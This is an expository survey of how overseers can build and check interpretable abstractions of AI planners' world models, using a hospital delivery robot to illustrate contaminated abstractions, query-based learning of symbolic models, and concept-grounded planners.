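# Interpretable abstractions of AI planners' world models for human oversight

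## A planner's world model and what an abstraction leaves out

An AI planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. A delivery robot that compares two routes before it sets off is a planner, and so is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. A planner makes these predictions with its world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and returns the next state. World models are usually too large or opaque for a person to read. Some are long lists of rules, and others are neural networks with millions of numerical weights.

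A person overseeing a planner may have to approve, question or stop what it does. This overseer could work from an abstraction of the planner's world model, which is a smaller model, often in words people already know, that treats many detailed situations as one. Whether the abstraction is useful to the overseer depends on which details it leaves out.

### States, actions and plans

An imaginary robot that carries supplies around a hospital can illustrate the terms. Four facts describe its situation completely: which room it is in (dock, corridor, store or ward), whether it is carrying a load, its battery level (one of three, and even the lowest is enough for a trip) and whether the corridor floor is wet. A concrete state is a full description like this, with every detail that affects what happens next. The robot has 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 concrete states. It is unsafe for the robot to be in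 the wet corridor with a load, so three of the states are unsafe, one for each battery level.

With a load, the trip from dock to ward takes 4 minutes by the corridor and 7 by the store. The floor is wet on one trip in ten. At the start of each trip, a sensor reports whether the floor is wet, and this does not change during the trip.

An action is something the planner can choose in a state, such as driving to a neighboring room. A transition is the step from one state to the next that the action causes. For example, driving from the dock to the corridor changes the room but not the load or the floor. Each action has a cost, here in minutes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define a plan as a sequence of actions, valid if it leads from the initial state to the goal and optimal if no valid plan costs less. If minutes are the only cost, the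 robot's optimal plan is to drive from the dock through the corridor to the ward, which costs 4 minutes on both wet and dry days.

A plan fixes every step in advance, whereas a policy assigns an action to each state. A policy helps when the outcome of an action or the starting state is uncertain. For example, a policy might include the rule "At the dock with a load, take the corridor if the floor is dry and the store if it is wet."

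Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses an electric taxi as its example. A move takes the taxi to the next square with probability 0.9 and leaves it stuck in traffic with probability 0.1, and it drains the battery in both cases. The taxi's state consists of two coordinates, a battery level and the passenger's status, so it is hardly more complicated than the hospital robot's. There are 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid, and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. A patient person could read through the hospital robot's 48 states one by one, but this quickly becomes impractical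 as the taxi's grid grows.

### World models as rules and as networks

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that the term names a function rather than an architecture. For oversight, the plain sense in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) is enough, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The Shanghai team adds that limited computing power forces any world model to compress the physical world. An overseer's summary therefore describes a model that already leaves out parts of the world.

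A symbolic model is a world model made of named facts and rules. In the version that Sreedharan and colleagues use, a state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To predict the next state, the planner removes the facts that the action makes false from the current set, adds the ones it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged.

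The standard notation for such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, explain that a PDDL model comes in two files. The domain file contains the predicates (the kinds of fact the model can express) and the actions, and it stays the same from task to task. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In a domain file for the hospital robot, driving could look like this:

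```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, so this one action covers every drive between neighboring rooms. The robot must be in the first room, and a door must connect that room to the second. Afterwards the robot is in the second room and no longer in the first. A reader can learn this notation in perhaps a minute and then check the rule against the building. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) argues more generally that structured models are easier to track and verify than free text because they set out entities, preconditions and effects explicitly.

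The action doesn't mention the wet floor. This omission isn't an error, because the robot can roll through a wet corridor and the rule predicts the next room correctly whether the floor is wet or dry. A symbolic model's vocabulary is the set of named facts available for describing the world. That vocabulary can be enough to predict where the robot goes and still lack the fact an overseer cares about.

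A learned world model does the same job without visible rules. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe its two main parts in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for training and testing such models. The encoder is a neural network that compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent. The predictor is a second network that takes a latent and an action and computes the next latent. A separate planning algorithm or policy uses these predictions to choose actions.

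*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with about 15 million parameters on recorded camera frames and actions, without a reward signal or image labels. Its encoder turns each frame into a latent, a list of 192 numbers. To plan, the system encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal, generates random sequences of actions, and uses the predictor to estimate the latent each sequence would end in. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between that latent and the goal's. It then keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them, and repeats. The whole search takes less than a second. The robot carries out only the first few actions before the system plans again from a new image, because prediction errors accumulate over long sequences.

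This procedure scores plans only by a distance between latents, so a detail the encoder drops cannot affect which plan is chosen. To see roughly what the 192 numbers in a latent retain, Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn latents back into pictures. The pictures of predicted futures kept the overall layout of the scene but only partly preserved finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Some of this loss may come from that network, so the pictures are only suggestive evidence of what the latent lacks.

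The PDDL action also hides the fact that a camera rarely shows the whole state. The hospital robot at the dock cannot see the corridor floor and has only the sensor's report from the start of the trip. Kim therefore defines the latent as a function of the whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest image. Even with a perfect camera, a latent that kept only the current view would lose the report once it was out of view.

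### Abstractions and their fibers

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns an abstract state to every concrete state. Abel's thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it this way. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* (1995), a planning paper, gives essentially the same definition, requiring the function to be total (every concrete state gets an abstract state) and many-to-one (many concrete states can share one). The definition places very few restrictions on the choice of φ. Abel says the central question in the theory is what information to throw away.

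The fiber of an abstract state is the set of all concrete states that φ maps to it. Fibers never overlap, and together they cover the whole state space.

One abstraction for the hospital robot keeps the room and the load but drops the battery and the floor. It has 4 × 2 = 8 abstract states. Each has a fiber of 6 concrete states, one for each combination of three battery levels and two floor conditions. The fiber of "corridor, carrying" contains 3 states with a dry floor, which are safe, and 3 with a wet floor, which are unsafe. An overseer who sees only "corridor, carrying" cannot tell whether the robot is in a safe state.

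This is a contaminated fiber. A fiber can also be contaminated with respect to an action, if the action leads to a safe outcome from some of the fiber's states and an unsafe one from others. "Dock, carrying" is an example. All 6 of its concrete states are safe, since the robot is still at the dock, but driving into the corridor ends safely from 3 of them and unsafely from the other 3. This fiber arguably matters more to an overseer who has to approve a trip before it begins.

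An abstraction also needs a model of how abstract states change, and here there is some choice, because the concrete states in one fiber may behave differently. The usual answer is a weighted average, which *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) sets out as follows. The probability that action a leads from abstract state A to abstract state B is

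P(B | A, a) = Σ w(s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where s runs over the fiber of A and s′ over the fiber of B. The weights w(s) within a fiber add up to 1, and can reflect how often the system is in each of the fiber's states. Schmidt and colleagues compare this with two alternatives. One replaces the average with an interval that contains every probability found in the fiber. The other turns the model into a game, in which an opponent picks the concrete state from the fiber and the planner has to cope with the choice.

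In the 8-state hospital model, all three constructions agree that driving from "dock, carrying" to the corridor leads to "corridor, carrying" with probability 1, because this holds for every concrete state in the fiber. They differ if "corridor, carrying" is split into safe and unsafe halves while "dock, carrying" is left whole. The average then gives a probability of 0.1 of ending in the unsafe half, if the weights match how often the floor is wet. The interval runs from 0 to 1. In the game, the probability is 1 because a hostile opponent picks a wet day. The average is the most natural choice for estimating delivery times, but it is probably the most misleading for deciding about today's trip, since the true probability on any particular day is either 0 or 1 and the sensor has already reported which.

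Refinement means splitting abstract states by restoring a distinction that the abstraction had dropped. If the hospital adds the floor to the room and the load, it gets 16 abstract states, each with a fiber of 3 concrete states. None of them is contaminated in either sense, so the abstraction can still leave out the battery.

### Planning, explaining and verifying

People build abstractions for at least three purposes, and a map that serves one of them may serve another badly.

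The oldest purpose of abstraction in planning is speed. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) describes grouping similar concrete states until a large or even infinite problem becomes a finite one small enough to search for a plan. The abstraction must keep whatever affects the choice of a good plan, and researchers have several exact criteria for when two states are similar enough to merge. *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (2022) gives a simple rule that keeps the facts in the preconditions of actions or in the goal, since these are enough to check whether an action is possible and whether the planner has finished. For the hospital robot with the goal "in the ward, carrying the load", this rule keeps the room, because driving depends on it, and the load, because it is part of the goal. It drops the battery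 and the floor. A sensible planning rule therefore produces the 8-state abstraction, and a planner that counts minutes finds the same 4-minute route with 8 states as with 48.

An abstraction meant for explanation should instead keep the details that a person lacks and that change which plan is best. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the model a robot plans with from an observer's model of the robot. In one of their illustrations, a robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer doesn't have the arm in mind, so the detour looks like a mistake. Explaining the plan means giving the observer the facts that would make the detour look sensible. Those facts also have to be in a vocabulary the observer shares. When the planner's model is a network with no such vocabulary, Sreedharan and colleagues propose that users name the concepts and that engineers train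 a classifier to recognize each one.

Suppose the hospital has set up its planner to avoid the wet corridor when carrying a load. A nurse who waits 7 minutes for a 4-minute delivery wants to know why. The 8-state model contains nothing that explains the delay. Adding the battery level would make the summary look more complete, but it wouldn't help either.

Verifying a planner means checking that it never brings about something bad, or does so only with a small enough probability. An abstraction used for this must preserve the differences between safe and unsafe states, and the differences that determine whether an action leads from one to the other. The abstraction is sound for safety if every behavior that looks safe in it is safe in the concrete system, and one can sometimes prove this. In the taxi example of Schmidt and colleagues, the property to check is whether the taxi runs out of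 battery. An abstraction for that property can merge states that differ only in the passenger's status, even though the task of delivering the passenger depends on that status.

A map for the hospital robot that keeps only safety has two abstract states, "safe" (45 concrete states) and "unsafe" (3), so it never puts a safe state and an unsafe one in the same fiber. But the 45 safe states include loaded robots at the dock on both dry and wet days, so the fiber is contaminated with respect to driving into the corridor. An overseer can use this map to detect that the robot is already in an unsafe state, but not to prevent it from getting there.

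Kim similarly argues that a learned latent should be judged by what it is sufficient for, not by how much it preserves. Two of the gaps he describes bear on oversight. First, a latent can be good enough to forecast future observations and still lack distinctions that affect which action is best. If a wet floor and a dry one look the same to the robot's camera, a system that only has to predict camera images need not distinguish them. Second, a model trained only on what happened may not be able to determine what would have happened under another action. If every loaded robot in the training data took the store on wet days, the data contain no loaded trip through a wet corridor, so the model's prediction for one is guesswork. Kim presents these points as consequences of known results in decision theory and causal inference, and they don't depend on any particular architecture.

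### What an overseer has to ask

An overseer using an abstract model needs to determine whether it accurately describes the planner and whether it includes what matters.

It is hard to establish whether an abstract model is true of a learned system, because a network can behave as if it contained the model without containing it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that perfectly predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. It seems unhelpful to call the table a model of the game, so they propose a definition based on the network's internal activations. For example, a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images contains a floor plan if some simple function of its activations, such as a linear one, gives the robot's position on the plan, and this matches the position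 a person would mark after looking at the room. The network has learned the floor plan only if, in addition, no equally simple function can compute the position from the raw camera image. These criteria deliberately cover only how the network represents states. They don't test whether it also predicts the effects of actions as the abstract model describes, which is the larger part of the question for a planner.

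A true abstraction is also easy to produce if truth is the only requirement. Maes and colleagues note that training LeWorldModel on prediction error alone would reward an encoder that gives every image the same latent, because the predictor would then always be right. In the terms used here, this is an abstraction with a single fiber that contains the whole world, and they have to add a second term to the training objective to prevent it. The 8-state hospital model is a milder case. All its transitions are correct, but it merges the 3 unsafe states with 3 safe ones.

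The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose the overseer receives the 16-state model, which includes the floor and so shows everything that matters, with a note that the robot takes loads through the store on wet days. If the planner actually minimizes only time, the note is wrong. The overseer approves the trip, and one time in ten the robot drives its load through the wet corridor.

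## Learning a symbolic model of a planner from outside

An overseer can check a description of a planner by testing the planner. The hospital's overseer could run the robot in a simulator, carrying a load while the floor is wet, and see whether it goes through the store. Since 2019, researchers at Arizona State University have developed algorithms that choose such tests automatically and build a symbolic model from the results. The algorithms don't need access to the planner's code or network weights. The planner only has to accept instructions and carry them out, usually in a simulator.

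### Eliminating candidate models with queries

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) sets out the basic method, the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. The planner's makers supply a simulator and the names of the actions it accepts. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts and, for each fact, a small program that checks whether it is true in a given simulator state. The algorithm must work out the preconditions and effects of every action.

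An action's precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The action can then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each fact and action, but two are redundant because they set the fact to the value the precondition already requires. With the remaining seven, two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰ candidate models, or about 280 million.

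The algorithm avoids testing each of these by settling one small question at a time. Suppose it has to decide how the fact "carrying" enters the precondition of the hospital robot's "load" action. There are three candidates: the robot must already be carrying something, it must not be, or it doesn't matter. The candidates are otherwise identical, and they leave open whatever the algorithm hasn't settled yet.

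The algorithm picks two candidates and looks for a query on which they disagree. A query consists of a starting state and a plan, such as "start in the store with no load, then load." This plan fails if the robot must already be carrying something in order to load, and works if carrying doesn't matter. The robot tries the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. Here it completes one step and ends in "store, carrying", so the algorithm eliminates the candidate that requires the robot to be carrying something already.

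To separate the other two candidates, the algorithm tries a query in which the robot already has a load. The robot completes zero steps. This failure doesn't eliminate either candidate, because the cause could be a precondition that the algorithm hasn't reached yet, such as being in the right room. So the algorithm finds a state in which the robot can load and adds facts to see which ones stop the action. Adding "carrying" stops it, so the robot must not be carrying anything when it loads.

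Finding a query is a planning problem. The algorithm combines two candidates into one model that tracks the facts separately under each. The goal is to reach a state where the facts differ, or where only one candidate allows the next action. An ordinary planning program can search for such a state, and Verma and colleagues prove that the combined problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists. Each elimination also saves a lot of work because the candidates leave other questions open, so rejecting one also rules out three more detailed models at the next level, nine at the level after that, and so on.

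The correctness claim is that the algorithm always stops and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the planner's own. This assumes that the planner's true model can be written in the user's vocabulary, that actions have deterministic effects, and that preconditions are plain lists of required facts.

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition. It needed 17 queries for the simplest, which had 3 actions and 5 facts that could appear in them, and 535 for Freecell, a card game with 10 actions and 100 such facts. It also recovered the correct model in two simulated games whose states were given as images, averaging 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. For these games, the researchers wrote an image classifier for each fact. All of these domains already had a PDDL model, so the tests show that the search works but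 not how often a real planner fits the assumption that such a model exists.

### From actions to capabilities

A planner's available actions can reveal little about what it can achieve. For example, a program that plays a video game may have only keystrokes as actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore distinguishes actions from capabilities, which are the changes an agent can bring about by planning, such as defeating a monster. A software update can change an agent's capabilities even if the keystrokes stay the same.

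Their algorithm gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It translates each state into the user's vocabulary and drops consecutive repeats. Each change between the remaining states is a candidate capability. For the hospital robot, a recording of thousands of wheel positions might shrink to "dock, carrying", "corridor, carrying" and "ward, carrying", which gives two candidates. The algorithm then completes their preconditions and effects with queries like those above. The agent doesn't accept these capabilities as commands, so each query gives it two concrete states and tests whether it can get from one to the other.

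The main guarantee is that each capability is realizable, meaning that from every concrete state that fits the precondition, some sequence of actions leads to the described effect. A further theorem is that, with unlimited random recordings, the algorithm will with probability 1 find every capability the vocabulary can express. Both results assume a deterministic, fully observable world and a vocabulary that can express the true model. They also assume local connectivity, meaning that the agent can get from any concrete state to any other state that the vocabulary describes identically.

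The tests used four small grid games, in which some agents searched for plans and others followed hand-written policies. Larger grids required more queries, and the hand-written policies usually required more than the search agents because they often failed to reach the requested states. In a user study, people predicted behavior faster and more accurately from the learned capabilities than from keystrokes.

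*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) then addressed uncertain outcomes with QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation). Each query is a policy that the planner carries out several times from the same starting state. QACE first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs. In the paper's example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is free, it has charge and it is in the same place as the item. When it tries, it ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

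A learned model is sound if every transition it allows can really happen, and complete if it allows every transition that can happen. QACE's model is both when it uses the same vocabulary as the true model. Its probabilities then converge to the true ones as the number of repetitions grows, provided that the different outcomes can be told apart in at least one state.

The five test agents included the café robot, a warehouse robot and an elevator controller, all simulated. QACE learned from one problem with at most seven objects and was tested on larger ones. On the four agents that allowed a comparison, QACE used at most 4% of the samples that an earlier method, GLIB-G, took to reach its best accuracy. GLIB, which explores by sampling distant goals, was slightly faster only on the warehouse robot, which has just two capabilities.

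Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, combined capability discovery with probabilistic models and applied both to agents built on language models. Their algorithm, PCML, also allows conditions that contain "or". It keeps two models of the planner. The pessimistic model covers only states in which PCML has already observed the planner using the capability. The optimistic model extends each rule to every state that hasn't been observed to follow a different rule. PCML searches for a policy whose results the two models predict differently, has the planner carry it out, and updates both models. When it runs out of time or stops learning, it returns the pessimistic model.

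This procedure found some odd behavior. One agent used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a 7 × 7 grid with keys and locked doors. When told to go to the northwest quarter, it succeeded 10% of the time, and as a side effect it picked up a key and opened a door it didn't need. It fetched a blue key 80% of the time when it started in the northwest, but failed when it started near the key. A simulated robot arm controlled by Llama-3.1-8B put a green block on a yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the entire tower. These are small language models, so we can probably infer little about stronger ones from these figures. Still, an overseer would want to know about side effects like these before giving an instruction.

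PCML's predictions were about 60% closer to the grid agent's behavior than those of a model learned from random tests. For the robot arm the gain was only about 20%, which Bramblett and colleagues attribute to the arm's erratic behavior. They prove that the learned model converges to the true one with unlimited samples if the vocabulary can express it. They describe the optimistic model inconsistently, defining it as complete with respect to the collected data but calling it sound in their first theorem. The definition seems correct, since this model is designed to predict transitions that nobody has observed.

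### Re-assessment after a change

Planners change through updates, further learning and worn parts, and repeating every query after each change is inefficient. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) instead starts from the old model and a few observations of the changed planner. Its example is a rover that used to collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but now needs a full charge.

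New abilities are easy to spot if the rover does something that the old model rules out. Lost abilities are harder to spot because a recording shows only what the rover did. The method therefore has the planner find the shortest plans. If the old model gives a shorter plan than the one the rover used, the rover has probably lost an ability. The method then finds the first action where the two plans differ and queries only the parts of the model that seem to have changed.

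The theorem for this method is weaker than the one for the original algorithm, because it guarantees only that the new model is consistent with all observations and answers, and such a model can still be wrong. Nayyar and colleagues tested the method in six planning domains, with a single recording of ten actions in each. When half of the old model's entries had changed, the method took 61 queries on average in the Rovers domain, while the original algorithm took 316 to reach the same accuracy. In Gripper, it took 6.5 queries instead of 15. When every entry had changed, the learned models were still at least 50% accurate, but the original algorithm's models were always fully accurate.

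The remaining errors arise because the method rechecks an entry only when an observation conflicts with the old model. Suppose an update removes the hospital robot's rule against taking loads through the wet corridor. A recording of one dry trip looks the same before and after the update, so the method would not query the rule. For safety checks after an update, it seems wise to choose the recordings deliberately or run the full set of queries.

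### Explaining a single decision

An overseer who needs an explanation of one decision may not need a complete model. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2022) build a partial symbolic model that covers only the situation the user asks about. The user proposes an alternative plan, and the system explains in the user's own concepts why that plan would fail or cost more. They tested this on the video game Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban.

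Suppose the hospital's planner treats driving a load into the wet corridor as impossible, and a nurse asks why the robot didn't go that way. The nurse's concepts include "floor dry" and "battery full", both of which were false at the time. The system samples similar states in which a loaded robot can enter the corridor. In one of them the battery is low, so "battery full" cannot be a precondition. "Floor dry" is true in all of them, so the system gives it as the explanation.

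It could also have survived by luck, which is why the explanation comes with a confidence score based on Bayes' rule. If a dry floor really is a precondition, it will be present in every successful sample. If it isn't, it will be present only as often as dry floors occur among the samples, say with frequency q. Starting from even odds, and ignoring errors by the classifiers that recognize the concepts, n successful samples that all have dry floors give a confidence of

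1 / (1 + qⁿ).

If half of the sampled states have dry floors, five successes give 97% confidence, but if nine in ten do, as on real hospital days, they give only 63%. A concept that is nearly always true therefore needs many more samples, or samples chosen to include states where it is false.

### A fact the vocabulary cannot express

All of these methods depend on a vocabulary that someone else supplies. Suppose the hospital's vocabulary includes the room, the load and the battery but leaves out "floor wet". This leaves 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 abstract states, each with a fiber of two concrete states, one dry and one wet. The overseer wants to learn what the robot does when it is at the dock with a load and receives the command "advance toward the ward".

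If the robot only minimizes time, it drives into the corridor on both wet and dry days. Each query gets the same answer in both conditions, so the learner never sees a contradiction. Its final model correctly predicts the room, the load and the battery, but further queries in this vocabulary would never reveal the unsafe trips.

If the robot avoids the corridor when its floor is wet, the same command takes it to the corridor on some days and to the store on others. The original algorithm assumes deterministic effects, and its implementation stores each answer and reuses it when the query repeats. The learned model therefore always predicts the corridor if the simulator's floor was dry the first time, and always predicts the store if it was wet. The correctness theorem doesn't apply, because no deterministic model in this vocabulary is correct.

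QACE would treat the floor's condition as random and predict the corridor with probability 0.9 and the store with probability 0.1. This is the weighted average again, which doesn't help predict today's trip. QACE may not even learn these probabilities, because the experiments used five repetitions per query. If the simulator draws a new floor for each repetition, all five are dry with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it resets to exactly the same state each time, all five have the same floor.

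Leaving a fact out of the vocabulary isn't always harmful. In the Zelda-like game used to test capability discovery, the vocabulary didn't include the direction the player was facing, although some keystrokes work only when the player faces the right way. The player can turn around, so local connectivity can still hold. The hospital robot, however, cannot dry the floor, so it cannot get from the wet state in a fiber to the dry one, and the guarantee that its capabilities are realizable no longer applies.

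So an overseer can detect a missing fact only if it affects something the vocabulary does cover. If a robot with deterministic controls seems to choose its route at random, the overseer has good reason to look for a missing fact. Unfortunately, only the robot that avoids the wet floor provides this clue. The overseer would learn of the problem with the robot that ignores the wet floor only if the vocabulary included some consequence, such as a spilled load.

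Verma and colleagues make the same difficulty precise in their theorem about QACE. They show that the learned model is sound even if the learner's vocabulary is only part of the true one, but they guarantee completeness only if the two vocabularies are the same. "Sound" here means that the model includes no impossible transitions. An overseer mainly needs to know that the model leaves out no dangerous ones, which is closer to completeness, and that guarantee no longer holds when the vocabulary is missing a fact.

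High measured accuracy doesn't show that the vocabulary is adequate either. Bramblett and colleagues evaluate PCML by comparing its predictions with new runs of the planner, after translating both into the same vocabulary. A model could score perfectly on this test and still omit the wet floor. Similarly, when the optimistic and pessimistic models agree, the data have determined the rules that this vocabulary can express, but the vocabulary could still be inadequate.

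Local explanations can do a little better. If "floor dry" isn't among the nurse's concepts, the samples may eliminate every other candidate, and the lack of an explanation is then a useful warning that a concept may be missing. But if the battery happened to be full in all the successful samples, "battery full" would not be eliminated, and the nurse would get a false explanation with a fairly high confidence score.

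### What a planner can do and what it predicts

When a simulator answers the queries, the learned model describes what happens when the planner acts, which can differ from what the planner's own world model predicts. Suppose the robot's world model ignores the floor and predicts that every load arrives intact, while in the simulator some loads spill on wet days. If the vocabulary includes spills, a capability model would record them, but it wouldn't show whether the planner had predicted the spills and accepted the risk or had failed to predict them. These two faults need different repairs, though an overseer who only has to approve today's trip may not care which one occurred.

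Verma and colleagues suggested in their 2019 paper that queries could go to the planner's own lookahead model if it has a reliable one. The result would be the planner's assessment of itself, which helps only if the planner uses the same predictions to choose its actions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a planner's choices between goals determine an approximate world model if the planner is competent at enough goals. They assume that the planner sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other. They also assume that the planner picks each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far.

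A goal here is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The planner counts as competent if its probability of achieving each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. It doesn't have to be rational in any other way, and its architecture and training don't matter.

In the proof, the overseer offers the planner two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For the hospital robot, one goal could be "go to the store, then have a wet floor on more than k of the next 20 trips", and the other "go to the corridor, then have a wet floor on at most k of the next 20 trips". The robot cannot influence the floor, so it should choose whichever count is more likely, and its first move shows which goal it chose. If the floor is wet on one trip in ten, "more than k" is more likely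 for k = 0 and k = 1, with probabilities of 88% and 61%. At k = 2, "at most k" becomes more likely, at 68%, so an ideal planner switches to the second goal there, and the overseer can infer a rate of about 2 in 20. A planner that switched only at k = 5 would be acting as if wet floors were much more common than they are.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem states that

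|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the planner becomes more reliable (smaller δ) or can handle longer goals (larger n). When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Richens and colleagues report that their algorithms recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

Suppose a planner handles goals with 101 steps and achieves them at least half as often as the best possible planner. For the wet floor, with P = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. For a hazard with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, or six times the hazard's probability. Such a planner could meet this definition of competence without having learned that the hazard exists. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, and these may be the most important ones for an overseer.

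The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is also a problem for safety because it rules out irreversible accidents, such as a robot falling down the stairs and never moving again. The theorem also provides no useful information about planners that can handle only one sub-goal. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if a planner optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, its choices place no meaningful bounds on the transition probabilities.

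Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the planner's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. The planner might not use such a model, like the tic-tac-toe program with its lookup table. The reconstruction is also a table of probabilities of moving between concrete states, with no names that a person would recognize. To learn what the robot expects of wet floors, the overseer has to set goals that mention them, and won't do so if their vocabulary has no term for a wet floor.

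## Planners whose world model is symbolic from the start

Engineers can build a planner that makes its predictions by applying the same written rules the overseer reads, so nobody has to test whether the rules describe those predictions. Gaps in the vocabulary also become easier to spot. If the rules never mention the floor, the overseer can tell that the planner ignores it, whereas querying a finished planner from outside might never have revealed this.

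Someone still has to write the rules, or a system has to learn them. Something also has to connect each fact in the rules to what the robot's sensors record.

### Concept-grounded world models

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., 2026) keeps the neural encoder of a learned world model but replaces the predictor with written rules, a design called a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM). The encoder takes an image of a grid-based game and gives each concept in each cell a degree of truth between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "lava in row 3, column 5". The predictor applies the rules to these numbers and the chosen action, and needs no training.

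The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time, such as "next", "eventually" and "always", to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Transition rules define how each action changes the state. Constraints, such as "there is always exactly one agent", hold in every recording of the game. Specification formulas, such as "the agent eventually steps on lava", hold in only some recordings. The training labels indicate whether each formula holds in each recording, but not what the individual images show.

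Training adjusts the encoder until the symbols it produces from the images fit this knowledge. For example, one constraint is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right must be a wall. Over many recordings, this constraint trains the encoder to label the pixel patterns that block the agent as walls.

For this to work, the truth of a formula has to vary smoothly with the encoder's output. If A and B have degrees of truth a and b, CGWM can compute "A and B" as ab, "A or B" as a + b − ab, and "not A" as 1 − a. The training algorithm can then calculate which small changes to the encoder would make a formula truer.

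A rule of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an encoder could satisfy the rule about walls by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore prevent training from changing the "if" part of such rules. They also add a term that keeps degrees of truth away from 0 and 1 early in training. The encoder's F1 score is 1 when it finds every concept and makes no false detections. In the harder of their two games, it scored 1.00 with both changes, 0.25 when training could change the "if" part, and 0.63 without the added term.

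CGWM plans by a similar calculation. Suppose the hospital robot is at the dock with a load on a wet day. Its goal is to be in the ward eventually and never to be in the wet corridor with a load. The plan starts undecided, with degree c for driving into the corridor and 1 − c for driving into the store, and its second action is to drive on to the ward. "Eventually in the ward" has degree 1 − c(1 − c), since both rooms lead there, and the safety condition has degree 1 − c. The goal as a whole therefore has degree

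(1 − c)(1 − c + c²).

This is 0.375 at c = 0.5, about 0.82 at c = 0.1, and 1 at c = 0. It rises steadily as c falls, so a search that keeps increasing it ends at the store. In the experiments, CGWM adjusted up to 40 actions at once in this way, starting from 128 random plans. The agent then carried out the action with the highest degree at each step. These degrees aren't probabilities, so an overseer shouldn't read them as the chance that a plan will work.

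The harder game, Two Rooms, has a button that opens a door and lava that ends the episode. With 3,200 training recordings, CGWM's encoder recognized every concept, and with 50 it still scored 0.98. NeSy-MM, an earlier system given the same rules and labels, scored 0.78 with 3,200. Andreoni and colleagues also tested a version of LeWorldModel, the neural world model described earlier. A simple classifier trained on the true concepts could read them perfectly from its latents for the current image. But after 40 predicted steps, the score for the agent and the door fell to 0.86, and to 0.57 with only 50 training recordings. CGWM's predictions didn't degrade like this because it applies exact rules at every step.

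The best version of CGWM solved 96.3% of the Two Rooms tasks, and 88.4% when the rooms contained three times as much lava. For a variant in which the door opens and closes at every step, the researchers replaced the transition rules and kept the encoder unchanged. CGWM solved 94.9% of these tasks, while LeWorldModel solved 7.2% without retraining.

LeWorldModel had some advantages in this comparison, including a reward signal for every image and a new image after every five actions. But CGWM was given the complete and correct rules of each game, including the new rules for the door, while LeWorldModel had to learn its predictions from data. The results therefore show how much correct rules help a planner, but not that such rules are easy to get. The games are also deterministic, and a single image shows everything that matters.

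Andreoni and colleagues say any plan CGWM finds is automatically safe, because lava ends the episode, so no plan that crosses it reaches the goal. This holds only if the encoder detected all the lava in the first image, since CGWM doesn't process another image after that. The success rates also don't distinguish agents that ran out of time from agents that stepped on lava.

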